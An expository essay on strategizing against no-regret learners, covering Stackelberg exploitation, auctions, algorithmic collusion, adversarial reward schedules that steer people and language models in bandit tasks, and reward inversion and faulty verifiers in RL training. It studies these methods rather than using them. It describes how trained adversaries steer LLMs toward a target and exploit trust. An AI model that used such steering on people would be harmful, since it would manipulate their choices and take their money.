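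Multiplicative weights resembles Exp3 but is for learners that see every arm's payoff after each round. It plays each arm with probability proportional to exp(η × total payoff so far), so an arm whose total is D below another's has probability at most exp(−ηD). With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, an arm that is 350 behind has probability at most exp(−3.5), or about 0.03. Since 350 is 0.035 × 10,000 and the probability is below 0.035, the learner is γ-mean-based with γ = 0.035. If η falls as 1/√T, γ falls almost as fast.

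Exp3 has to estimate the totals. Common versions that also play a random arm in a small share of rounds are mean-based, because the extra exploration keeps the estimates close enough to the truth. Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove this in *Mean-Based Algorithms* for a version that doesn't need to know T. Their bound on γ rules nothing out until it drops below 1, which takes about 108,000 rounds with three arms and one natural choice of settings, though Exp3 may become predictable much sooner.

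### What a leader earns by committing

Suppose one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, which can be a random mix of moves, and the other player picks the best reply to it. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can earn per round this way. If several replies are equally good for the other player, the definition assumes that player picks the one the leader prefers.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The leader takes the mix of actions it would play in the one-off game, adjusts it slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best, and plays it every round. Because the learner faces the same problem each round, it learns to give that reply. The proof assumes that, for each of the learner's arms, no mix of the other arms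 does at least as well whatever the leader plays.

A leader that changes its play over time can sometimes earn more. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the leader plays Up or Down and the learner plays Left, Mid or Right. Each cell below gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
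| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives the leader 2. But if the leader commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Up at least half the time, it gets 0 when the learner replies with Left and at most 0 on average when the learner replies with Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

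### Up for the first half, Down for the second

Now suppose the leader plays Up for 5,000 rounds and Down for another 5,000. The learner's running totals develop as follows:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Left and Right |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | Mid and Right |

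A learner that always plays the arm with the highest total reward so far plays Left for 5,500 rounds. It earns 500 in the first half of the game and loses it in the next 500 rounds. It then plays Right and earns nothing, so it finishes with 0. The best single arm would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. The leader earns 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, for a total of 9,000, or an average of 0.9 a round over all 10,000 rounds.

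A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually. If the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, the leader earns about 7,300, because the learner takes a while to settle on Left and the leader loses 2 whenever it plays Up against Mid or Right. The learner's regret is about 42.

Swap regret allows a separate substitute for each arm. The learner that followed the highest total played Right in 4,500 rounds, and Mid would have given a reward of 1 in each of them, so its swap regret is 4,500. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this because it compares the learner with playing Mid throughout, which would have lost 5,000 in the first half.

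### How no swap regret limits the leader

In this game, the leader's total payoff is at most twice the learner's swap regret, so the leader can't gain much from a learner with little swap regret. When the learner plays Right, the leader gets 2 from Down and −2 from Up. The learner would gain 1 against Down and lose 1 against Up by switching to Mid. The leader's total from the rounds where the learner plays Right is therefore twice what the learner would gain by switching. The leader never gets more than 0 when the learner plays Left or Mid.

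Deng and colleagues prove that, in every finite game of this kind, if the learner has no swap regret, any excess of the leader's average payoff over the Stackelberg value vanishes as T grows. They group the rounds by the arm the learner played. With no swap regret, each arm must be close to a best reply to the leader's average play in the rounds where the learner chose it. The leader therefore does little better in those rounds than if it had committed to that average play.

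Low ordinary regret is enough in two kinds of game. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it limits how much the leader can gain. It is also enough when the learner has only two arms, A and B, because ordinary regret then bounds swap regret. The learner could replace A with B, B with A, or both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from doing each. Ordinary regret bounds each of those gains, so it also bounds their sum.

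A learner with no swap regret can still earn less than it could have. In the earlier example where playing A raises the next round's rewards, a learner that always plays B has no swap regret but high policy regret.

Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Jon Schneider compared learning algorithms by what they earn when the opponent plays its best strategy against them. They call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. They proved in 2024 that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal and that multiplicative weights is not.

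### The price of the stronger guarantee

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn ordinary no-regret learners into one with no swap regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a version with one copy of an ordinary learner for each of the K arms:

1. Each copy recommends a probability for every arm.
2. The combined learner finds probabilities that stay the same if it picks a copy with those probabilities and then follows that copy's recommendation.
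3. It draws an arm from these probabilities.
4. Each copy receives the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of the arm it is responsible for.

The copy responsible for Right therefore learns mainly from rounds in which the combined learner is likely to play Right. In the Up/Down game, those rounds come mostly after the leader switches to Down. This copy has little record of Mid's losses from the first half, so it soon recommends Mid. The leader then gets −2 a round until it changes its play.

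A learner needs more data to keep swap regret low than to keep ordinary regret low. For a learner that sees every arm's payoff, Hartline gives bounds of 2h√(T ln K) on total regret and 2h√(TK ln K) on total swap regret, where h is the range of the payoffs. With these bounds, the learner needs K times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. With 100 arms, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about 430 and 4,300.

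In the Up/Down game, the learner's payoffs range from −1 to 1, so h is 2 and the bound on swap regret over 10,000 rounds is about 726. The leader can then earn at most 1,452, or about 0.15 a round. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to about 0.015 a round.

The leader's possible gain above the Stackelberg value can fall much more slowly in other games. Hartline gives an example in which the leader gains 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Left, while the learner would have earned only a small amount ε more by playing Right. The leader gets 0 from every other outcome, and its Stackelberg value is also 0. If the learner's average swap regret is r, the leader can still earn up to r/ε a round. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bound on its average swap regret takes about 55,000 rounds to fall below 0.01, and until then the bound allows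 the learner to play Left every round. It takes about 5.5 million rounds for the bound to limit the leader to 0.1 a round.

### Selling to a learning buyer

Mean-based learners first attracted attention as bidders in auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning. They study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes randomly each round, and the possible bids are the buyer's arms. Each round, the seller chooses which bids win and what price the buyer pays for each winning bid, but can never charge more than the bid.

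Suppose the item is worth 1 to the buyer in a quarter of rounds, 1/2 in another quarter and 1/4 in the rest. Over 12,000 rounds, the items are worth 6,000 in total. A fixed price of 1 sells 3,000 items, a price of 1/2 sells 6,000 and a price of 1/4 sells all 12,000, so each price earns 3,000. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can collect nearly 6,000 from a mean-based buyer, even without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed.

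The seller gives the item away to high bidders at first and charges them high prices later. In a round where the item is worth 1/2, a bid of 1 gains 1/2 if it wins for free and loses 1/2 if it wins at a price of 1. After many free wins, the total gain from bidding 1 is so high that the buyer keeps bidding 1 at a loss. To collect the full value, the seller must also coordinate the change from free to expensive across different bids.

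Braverman and colleagues find this auction unnatural because the buyer has to consider bidding more than the item is worth. In an ordinary first-price auction, where the winner pays its bid, overbidding is never worthwhile. A buyer that rules out overbidding is harder to exploit, but the seller can still earn more than with a fixed price by lowering the reserve (the minimum winning bid) over time.

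For example, the seller could set a reserve of 1/2 for the first 4,000 rounds and 1/4 for the remaining 8,000. The buyer keeps a separate set of totals for each value, and we assume it breaks ties in the seller's favour.

| Value of the item | What the buyer does | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 1/2 throughout | 1,500 |
| 1/2 | Bids 1/2, then 1/4 once the reserve falls | 1,000 |
| 1/4 | Buys at 1/4 once the reserve falls | 1,000 |

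The seller earns 3,500 instead of 3,000. The extra revenue comes from the rounds in which the item is worth 1. A bid of 1/4 wins nothing in the first 4,000 rounds. It gains more than a bid of 1/2 in each of the last 8,000, but its total catches up only at the very end.

A falling reserve can earn many times as much as the best fixed price for some distributions of values, though it can also earn only a tiny fraction of what the items are worth. The buyer can avoid being exploited this way by using a different algorithm, such as the version of Exp3 that Braverman and colleagues adapt using an idea similar to that behind no-swap-regret learning. Against this algorithm, the seller does best with a fixed price. Hartline notes that ordinary no-swap-regret learning isn't enough in general when players have private information, such as a buyer's value.

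*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full-value auction to several mean-based buyers. It also describes obstacles to extending the single-buyer solution when the buyers never overbid.

### High prices without threats

Sellers can also use learning algorithms to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise even if neither seller's strategy contains an explicit threat. Economists usually explain collusion by such threats, with each seller keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut.

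Two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to buyers. The cheaper seller gets all the sales, so competition should push the price close to zero. The first seller uses any no-regret algorithm. The second then chooses a fixed distribution, draws its prices from it at random, and never reacts to the first.

Suppose the second seller charges 1 with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Otherwise it charges between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities chosen so that, overall, its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns about 0.37 on average at any price in that range. The second seller can make a slight adjustment so that the first seller's best choice is a price just under 1, which the first seller's algorithm learns to charge. The first seller then makes a sale only when the second charges 1, and earns about 0.37 a round. The second seller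 makes the other sales at lower prices and also earns about 0.37, so buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

This is close to the price level that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report from numerical calculations, although their proofs guarantee a smaller share of the monopoly price. A no-swap-regret algorithm for the first seller doesn't prevent the high prices, because it only limits the second seller to roughly the Stackelberg value, which is high here. Both sellers gain at the buyers' expense, so the first has little reason to change its algorithm. If both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms instead, prices in this model converge to the competitive level.

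Hartline describes a proposal for regulators to test each seller for swap regret using data on its prices and sales. The second seller in the example would fail, because it could earn nearly 1 a round by always slightly undercutting the first. But regulators may not know the sellers' costs, and without them they can't tell a price well above a low cost from a competitive price with a high cost.

### Is the learner exploited or only predictable?

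Durmann and Kleber argue that "predictable" describes mean-based learners better than "exploitable". They show that the learner's regret in the Up/Down game is at most T(1.5√γ + 2γ). Because γ shrinks as T grows, this bound divided by T approaches zero. They also prove that one version of Exp3 is both mean-based and no-regret.

This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because they compare the leader's payoff with the Stackelberg value, while Durmann and Kleber compare the learner's payoff with that of the best single arm. In the worked example, the leader earns 9,000 more than its Stackelberg value while the learner's regret is 0. Durmann and Kleber also accept that earlier results suggest mean-based learners have internal regret, which is closely related to swap regret and compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing one arm with another.

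Being mean-based doesn't guarantee low regret either. Durmann and Kleber describe two arms that alternate in giving a reward of 1, after an initial reward of 1/2 that keeps their totals close. A learner that sees both rewards and reacts to very small differences between the totals almost always plays the arm that is about to give 0, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

Whether the opponent's gain harms the learner depends on the game. In the Up/Down game, the learner earns 0 while the leader gains 9,000. The learner would also earn 0 in the Stackelberg outcome where Up and Down are equally likely, so it loses nothing compared with that outcome. But if the leader always played Up, the leader would still earn its Stackelberg value of 0, and the learner would earn 0.1 a round.

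In the auction where the seller collects the items' full value, the buyer is left with almost nothing. In the auction with the falling reserve, the buyer gains 2,000, compared with 1,500 at a fixed price of 1/2 and 3,000 at a fixed price of 1/4. The seller would earn the same at either fixed price, so whether the buyer looks better or worse off depends on which price is used for comparison. A mean-based algorithm is a poor choice when the opponent can use its predictability to harm the learner, as the seller does in the first auction.

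### Finding the best exploitation

The plan of playing Up and then Down is easy to work out, but the leader's best sequence of moves in a larger game can be very hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe the task as steering. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on the differences between its arms' totals, so with three arms its state is a point in a plane. Each of the leader's moves pushes the point in some direction, and the learner's reply depends on which region the point is in. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best route.

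Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any efficient method for the leader must sometimes fall short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round. This holds even if the leader knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule, and even if the leader can randomise. Earlier work had proved this limit for multiplicative weights when the leader chooses a single move each round, while the new result covers a broad class of mean-based learners.

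The proof builds a game from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly linked. In the game, the leader must spend rounds "activating" a point before it can "harvest" a reward from it, and activating linked points triggers arms that limit the reward. A leader that could find a nearly optimal sequence could solve the original problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

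This gives learners little practical protection. The number of moves in the hard games grows with T, so the result doesn't apply to a small game such as Up/Down. A leader can also profit from a sequence that is far from the best one.

Zero-sum games are much easier for the leader. In each round, it can play the best reply to the learner's current probabilities, which earns at least the value of the game. The learner's regret bound limits how much more any sequence of actions could earn, so this strategy comes within that bound of the best possible total. The strategy is efficient whenever the learner's probabilities are easy to compute.

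A learner can mislead a leader who doesn't know its payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a leader who receives advice about how to play. Even if the advice is correct, a learner with no swap regret can act as though it had different payoffs and punish the leader for playing the Stackelberg strategy until the leader abandons it.

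## Can people and language models be steered by whoever controls the rewards?

People and language models can both be steered, even when they choose between two options that give rewards equally often. In a game of 100 choices, adversaries that controlled only the timing of the rewards got people to pick a target option about 70% of the time. They got three of four language models to pick it more than 90% of the time.

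### One hundred choices, fifty rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to design reward schedules that steer a person's choices. The person chooses 100 times between two options and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward, but not what the other option would have given. The designer must place exactly 25 rewards on each option and tries to make the person choose one of them, the target, as often as possible. In any round, one option, both or neither may carry a reward. A static schedule fixes all the rewards in advance, while a dynamic one sets each round's rewards based on the person's earlier choices.

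The opponent sets the true rewards rather than falsifying them, and commits to them before each choice. Either option alone earns exactly 25 over the session, so a person's regret is 25 minus what they earned. Someone who picks the target all 100 times has no regret, and no swap regret either, because switching to the other option throughout would also have earned 25. The regret guarantees that limit an opponent's gains in other games therefore don't prevent steering in this one. Choosing by coin toss does prevent it, and earns 25 on average under any schedule.

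Dan and Loewenstein first tried reward schedules on a simulated Q-learner, which estimates each option's reward from experience and more often chooses the one with the higher estimate. They compared a rule of thumb, which puts the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, with schedules optimised by computer. Some of these were optimised as if the learner followed CATIE, a rival model of human choice, instead of Q-learning.

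| How the designer placed the rewards | Target choices, static | Target choices, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | Not tested |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

A designer with the right model did much better than the rule of thumb, and one with the wrong model did slightly worse. So how well people can be steered depends on whether anyone has a good enough model of them.

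### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, didn't start from a theory of choice. They learned a model from data, in three steps:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it, to predict the next choice of 484 people who had played the task without an adversary.
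2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to place rewards against this model. The adversary earned a point whenever the model chose the target. Once it had put 25 rewards on an option, it could add no more there, and if it fell behind, the task placed the remaining rewards in the last rounds.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The first network followed each person's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary, which then set the next rewards.

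Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games, so it was trained on simulated people instead. The risk is that the adversary may push the simulation into situations that the original data didn't cover, where its predictions are poor. The adversary got the simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but real people 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

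In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target option repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without changing the person's behaviour much. The adversary used up the other option's rewards by assigning them to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that option. If the person switched to the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often again.

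Some simulated people tended to alternate between the two options. They would try the other option, get nothing and go back to the target in the next round. The adversary put the other option's reward in that round, so they kept missing it.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learner, and it played differently. It gave the target a few rewards in the first half and the other option none, then used up most of both quotas near the end. The Q-learner chose the target 73.4% of the time against this adversary, but the model of people chose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people got the Q-learner to choose the target 55.2% of the time. These results show the same sensitivity to the model that Dan and Loewenstein found, and they count against Q-learning as a description of how people play this game.

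### Patterns as bait

The competition drew 3,521 Mechanical Turk participants, each of whom played against one schedule. The organisers assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing best, which is a bandit method. The largest bias came from RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a dynamic algorithm that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They designed it by hand, based on a hunch that people like regularity and dislike having it interrupted.

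At first, every second choice of the target earns a reward. The interval then lengthens:

| Rounds | Target choices needed per reward |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | 2 |
| 12–25 | 3 |
| 26–40 | 4 |
| 41–60 | 5 |
| 61–80 | 4 |
| 81–100 | 3 |

If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern to win the person back. The algorithm places the other option's rewards in rounds when the target also has one, so a person following the pattern collects the target's reward and never sees the other option's. It puts any leftover rewards for the other option in the final rounds.

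The 262 people who faced either version of RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The rates for the two versions were 70.4% and 69.2%, each about five percentage points higher than the best static schedule, which had a rate of roughly 65%.

The organisers drew a different conclusion from their competition. Loewenstein (2025) reported that schedules built on quantitative models were the most effective, and according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, which reprints the university's announcement, those built on CATIE beat both Q-learning and psychological strategies. These claims probably concern the static track, where no schedule can react to the person. RaCaS could react, so its lead over the static schedules doesn't show whether people's taste for patterns is a better guide to their choices than a learning model is. The closest comparison is with Dezfouli and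 colleagues' adversary, which was also dynamic, used the same task and pay, and reached 70%. A hand-built rule and a trained network therefore seem to do about equally well, though they were tested on different groups of people.

It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from regularity. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on reward learning can't fully explain it. But RaCaS also gives the target early rewards and the other option none, and people who rarely try the other option rarely discover that it gives rewards too. Participants collected roughly three rewards from the target for each one from the other side, and the target also gave them more rewards per choice, so a learner that ignores patterns would favour it too. Giving the same number of early rewards at irregular intervals would help separate the two explanations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for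 experiments that vary the regularity, and acknowledge that feelings of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also contribute.

### What steering cost the people

Participants earned a fixed 40 cents plus 1 cent per reward. Those facing RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by tossing a coin, so by the usual measure they had no regret. They could still have done better. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Under the other algorithms the figures were 30.6 and 28.6. A typical participant therefore earned at least 3 cents less under RaCaS than under another schedule.

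With so little at stake, people have hardly any reason to work out how the rewards are set. Trying the other option once costs a quarter of a cent on average, and a better strategy might earn a few cents more. People might be more careful with a week's wages, but none of these experiments varied the stakes. The experiments also lasted only 100 rounds, too few for strong guarantees even with a good algorithm. Exp3's regret bound for two arms and 100 rounds is about 17, so it guarantees only about 8 of the 25 rewards that either option would have earned.

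Because each option has an equal quota of 25 rewards, a preference for the target can't come from its being better overall. A shop or an app that wants to steer its customers has no such quota. It can reward the behaviour it prefers and doesn't need to hide rewards for the alternative. The 70% figure therefore measures the effect of timing alone under equal quotas, and it doesn't predict how far a real company could shift purchases.

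Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare their result with the effects of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. The bias from RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations, while a meta-analysis they cite put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish only successes. I'd be wary of that comparison in most settings, but the reason for the difference here is fairly plain. RaCaS controlled all the feedback a person received for 100 rounds, which few nudges do.

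### What happens after a missed reward

Every tactic described so far depends on how people react when a choice earns no reward. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary trains them to keep choosing the target through unrewarded rounds, and under RaCaS a run of misses is part of the pattern. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for this effect inside a model of the players. They fitted recurrent networks to people's choices in the bandit task, using only four internal units so that the networks were simple enough to map completely.

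The map shows the network's fixed points, which are the values where its preference would settle if the same event kept repeating. For the event "chose the first option, got no reward", the fixed point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, the probability rises from about 44% to 75%. With an adversary, repeated misses leave people inclined to stay with the option instead of slightly inclined to switch. The fixed points for rewarded choices didn't change detectably.

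George and colleagues have described this result both as the adversary changing only specific parts of the decision process and as the adversary reshaping all of it. The bandit numbers fit the first description better.

They also propose auditing companies that control rewards by fitting a small network to each user's behaviour and raising a flag if the response to missed rewards drifts outside its normal range. They report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicts how susceptible the person is, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if susceptibility means the change in the fixed point, as the units suggest, anyone who starts lower has further to rise. A slope near −1 would then appear even if people's final values were unrelated to their starting values. Testing predictions made in advance on new users would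 settle whether the fixed point predicts susceptibility.

### Language models that lock on

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, gave the same task to four language models, all since replaced by newer ones. The prompt told the model it was a space explorer choosing between planets X and Y to find gold coins, and listed the results of its earlier trips. Without an adversary, each planet had a 25% chance of yielding coins. The team ran 100 games with GPT-4 and 200 with each of the others, then used Dezfouli and colleagues' method to train a separate adversary to steer each model toward planet X.

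| Model | Target choices without an adversary | Target choices with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

In some games GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 chose planet X almost every time, and in others planet Y, so the averages in the middle column don't show how they split their choices within a single game. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, settled on a planet once it had given them coins, and then rarely switched, whether or not it kept giving coins.

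This makes it easy for the adversary to steer the model by rewarding the target early and occasionally afterwards, and assigning the other planet's 25 rewards to trials when the model will never choose it. GPT-3.5 was harder to steer because it still switched after a run of failures, particularly once the target's rewards had run out. Its 68% is close to the figure for people.

Slightly newer models also tend to stick with one option. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model without an adversary, in 200 games per condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the models ran on the least random settings, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. After an unrewarded choice, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

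Locking on to one planet didn't lower the models' scores in that condition, since both planets were equally good, and they earned about 25 coins per game like everyone else. When X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%, they earned around 73 or 74 of the 75 coins expected from always choosing X. But the models nearly always tried X first, so a model that repeated its first choice would have scored just as well. Making Y the better planet would have been a harder test.

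Making the models' output more random didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time, and its earnings fell from 74 coins to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid answers, which scored zero, but these made up only about 2% of responses and so directly account for only about 2 of the 24 lost coins.

To explain the stubbornness, they fitted a standard learning model. After each choice, the estimated value V of the chosen planet moves towards the reward r by a fraction A of the difference:

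V ← V + A(r − V).

The probability of choosing Y is then 1/(1 + exp(−τ(V_Y − V_X))), where a larger τ makes choices more predictable. When the planets were equal, the fitted A was low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the analysis allowed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

The ceiling on τ weakens that conclusion. Suppose a reward counts as 1, the favoured planet has an estimated value of 0.25 and the other has 0. Even with τ at its ceiling of 5, the formula gives only a 78% chance of staying, so the model should leave about one round in five. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 left far less often. Either τ should be much higher, or the models tend to repeat their last choice regardless of its value. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency in future work.

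The models also answered in a single token, without reasoning first. A model that can reason before choosing, or write a short program to keep count, might behave quite differently, so these results are a poor guide to current systems used that way.

Whoever writes the prompt can influence a model without changing the rewards. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on slot machines that appeared in fixed groups, mostly pairs. For example, one machine might pay about 20 dollars and always appear beside one that pays 15, while another pays 25 and always appears beside one that pays 30. A learner that judges each machine against its neighbour will later prefer the 20-dollar machine to the 25-dollar one. People often make this mistake, and the models did too.

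The mistake became more common when the prompt explicitly compared the payoffs in each round. With those comparisons, the models chose correctly more often between machines from the same original group (82% against 75%) but less often between machines from different groups (73% against 77%). Both versions of the prompt reported every payoff accurately.

### When the opponent keeps the money

In the bandit task, the adversary gains only influence over the player's choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also used a game in which the adversary could take the player's money. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back as much as it likes. If the investor gives 10 and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, each ends the round with 20. People played the investor, and a trained adversary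 played the trustee.

An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Building up a good record and then exploiting it also works against mean-based learners. A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, also began with high repayments but used the resulting trust to keep both players' earnings high and close together. The designer can therefore choose the goal that the method steers people towards, including a fair one.

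Zhang and colleagues repeated the game with their four language models. The selfish trustee made 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing even when little came back. GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the four models to exploit in this game, although it had been the hardest to steer in the bandit task. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that the trustee had to keep making high repayments to get anything from them, and they finished ahead of it. Gemini-1.5 also finished ahead, with 224 units to the trustee's 205, though it would have kept 200 by investing nothing.

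## What happens when a model is trained on inverted or false rewards?

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write the kind of text that people would rate worst. The company was fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings, for example to continue a passage in a positive tone, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the developers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. They suggested letting every rater halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

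The output was fluent because the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drift. This kind of training maximises the rating minus that penalty, which is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. OpenAI says that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, probably because a minus sign in front of the whole quantity also reverses the penalty and so rewards the model for drifting away from normal English. The second flip restores the penalty, so only the rating is reversed.

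| What training maximises | Expected output |
|---|---|
| rating − β × drift | Fluent text with high ratings |
| −rating + β × drift | Gibberish |
| −rating − β × drift | Fluent text with low ratings |

When the penalty works, the optimal model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ · exp(r/β), where ρ is the text's original probability, r is its rating, and β is the penalty's strength. Reversing only the rating changes this to ρ · exp(−r/β). Suppose pleasant text has a rating of 1 and an original probability of 99%. Explicit text and gibberish both have a rating of −2, but their original probabilities are 1% and one in a million. At β = 0.5, reversing the ratings raises explicit text to about 80% but leaves gibberish below 0.01%.

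In 2022, drug-design researchers deliberately reversed a model's toxicity penalty, and the model proposed toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

### Training with a verifier

OpenAI's reward came from human ratings. For maths and programming, developers now often use a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running the code on test cases. The most common training algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats four steps:

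1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

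If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A fully inverted verifier would accept the six wrong answers instead, giving each right answer an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one 0.58. Every adjustment would have the same size but the opposite direction. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

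Real verifiers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The polarity J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

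### Wrong answers as arms of a bandit

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats each question as a small bandit problem. The arms are the approaches the model might take, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones. The most important quantity is p, the total probability of a wrong answer.

Suppose the verifier accepts right answers at rate q1 and wrong answers at rate q0, so J = q1 − q0. The share of all answers it accepts is m = q1 − Jp, and the standard deviation of the marks is s = √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the average advantage is (q1 − m)/s for right answers and (q0 − m)/s for wrong ones. These averages differ by J/s.

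In the simplest case, one adjustable number z inside the model controls p through p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each answer moves z by its advantage times the slope of the log of its probability, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Wrong answers occur with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is proportional to −p(1 − p) · J/s. A small change in z moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, this gives

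change in p per step = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and p approaches 0.
- If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is negative, wrong answers become more common and p approaches 1.

The formula also implies that a model can't learn to answer a question it never gets right, because the change is zero at p = 1, however accurate the verifier is. With an accurate verifier, learning is fastest when the model is right half the time. At p = 0.87, learning is about 30% as fast.

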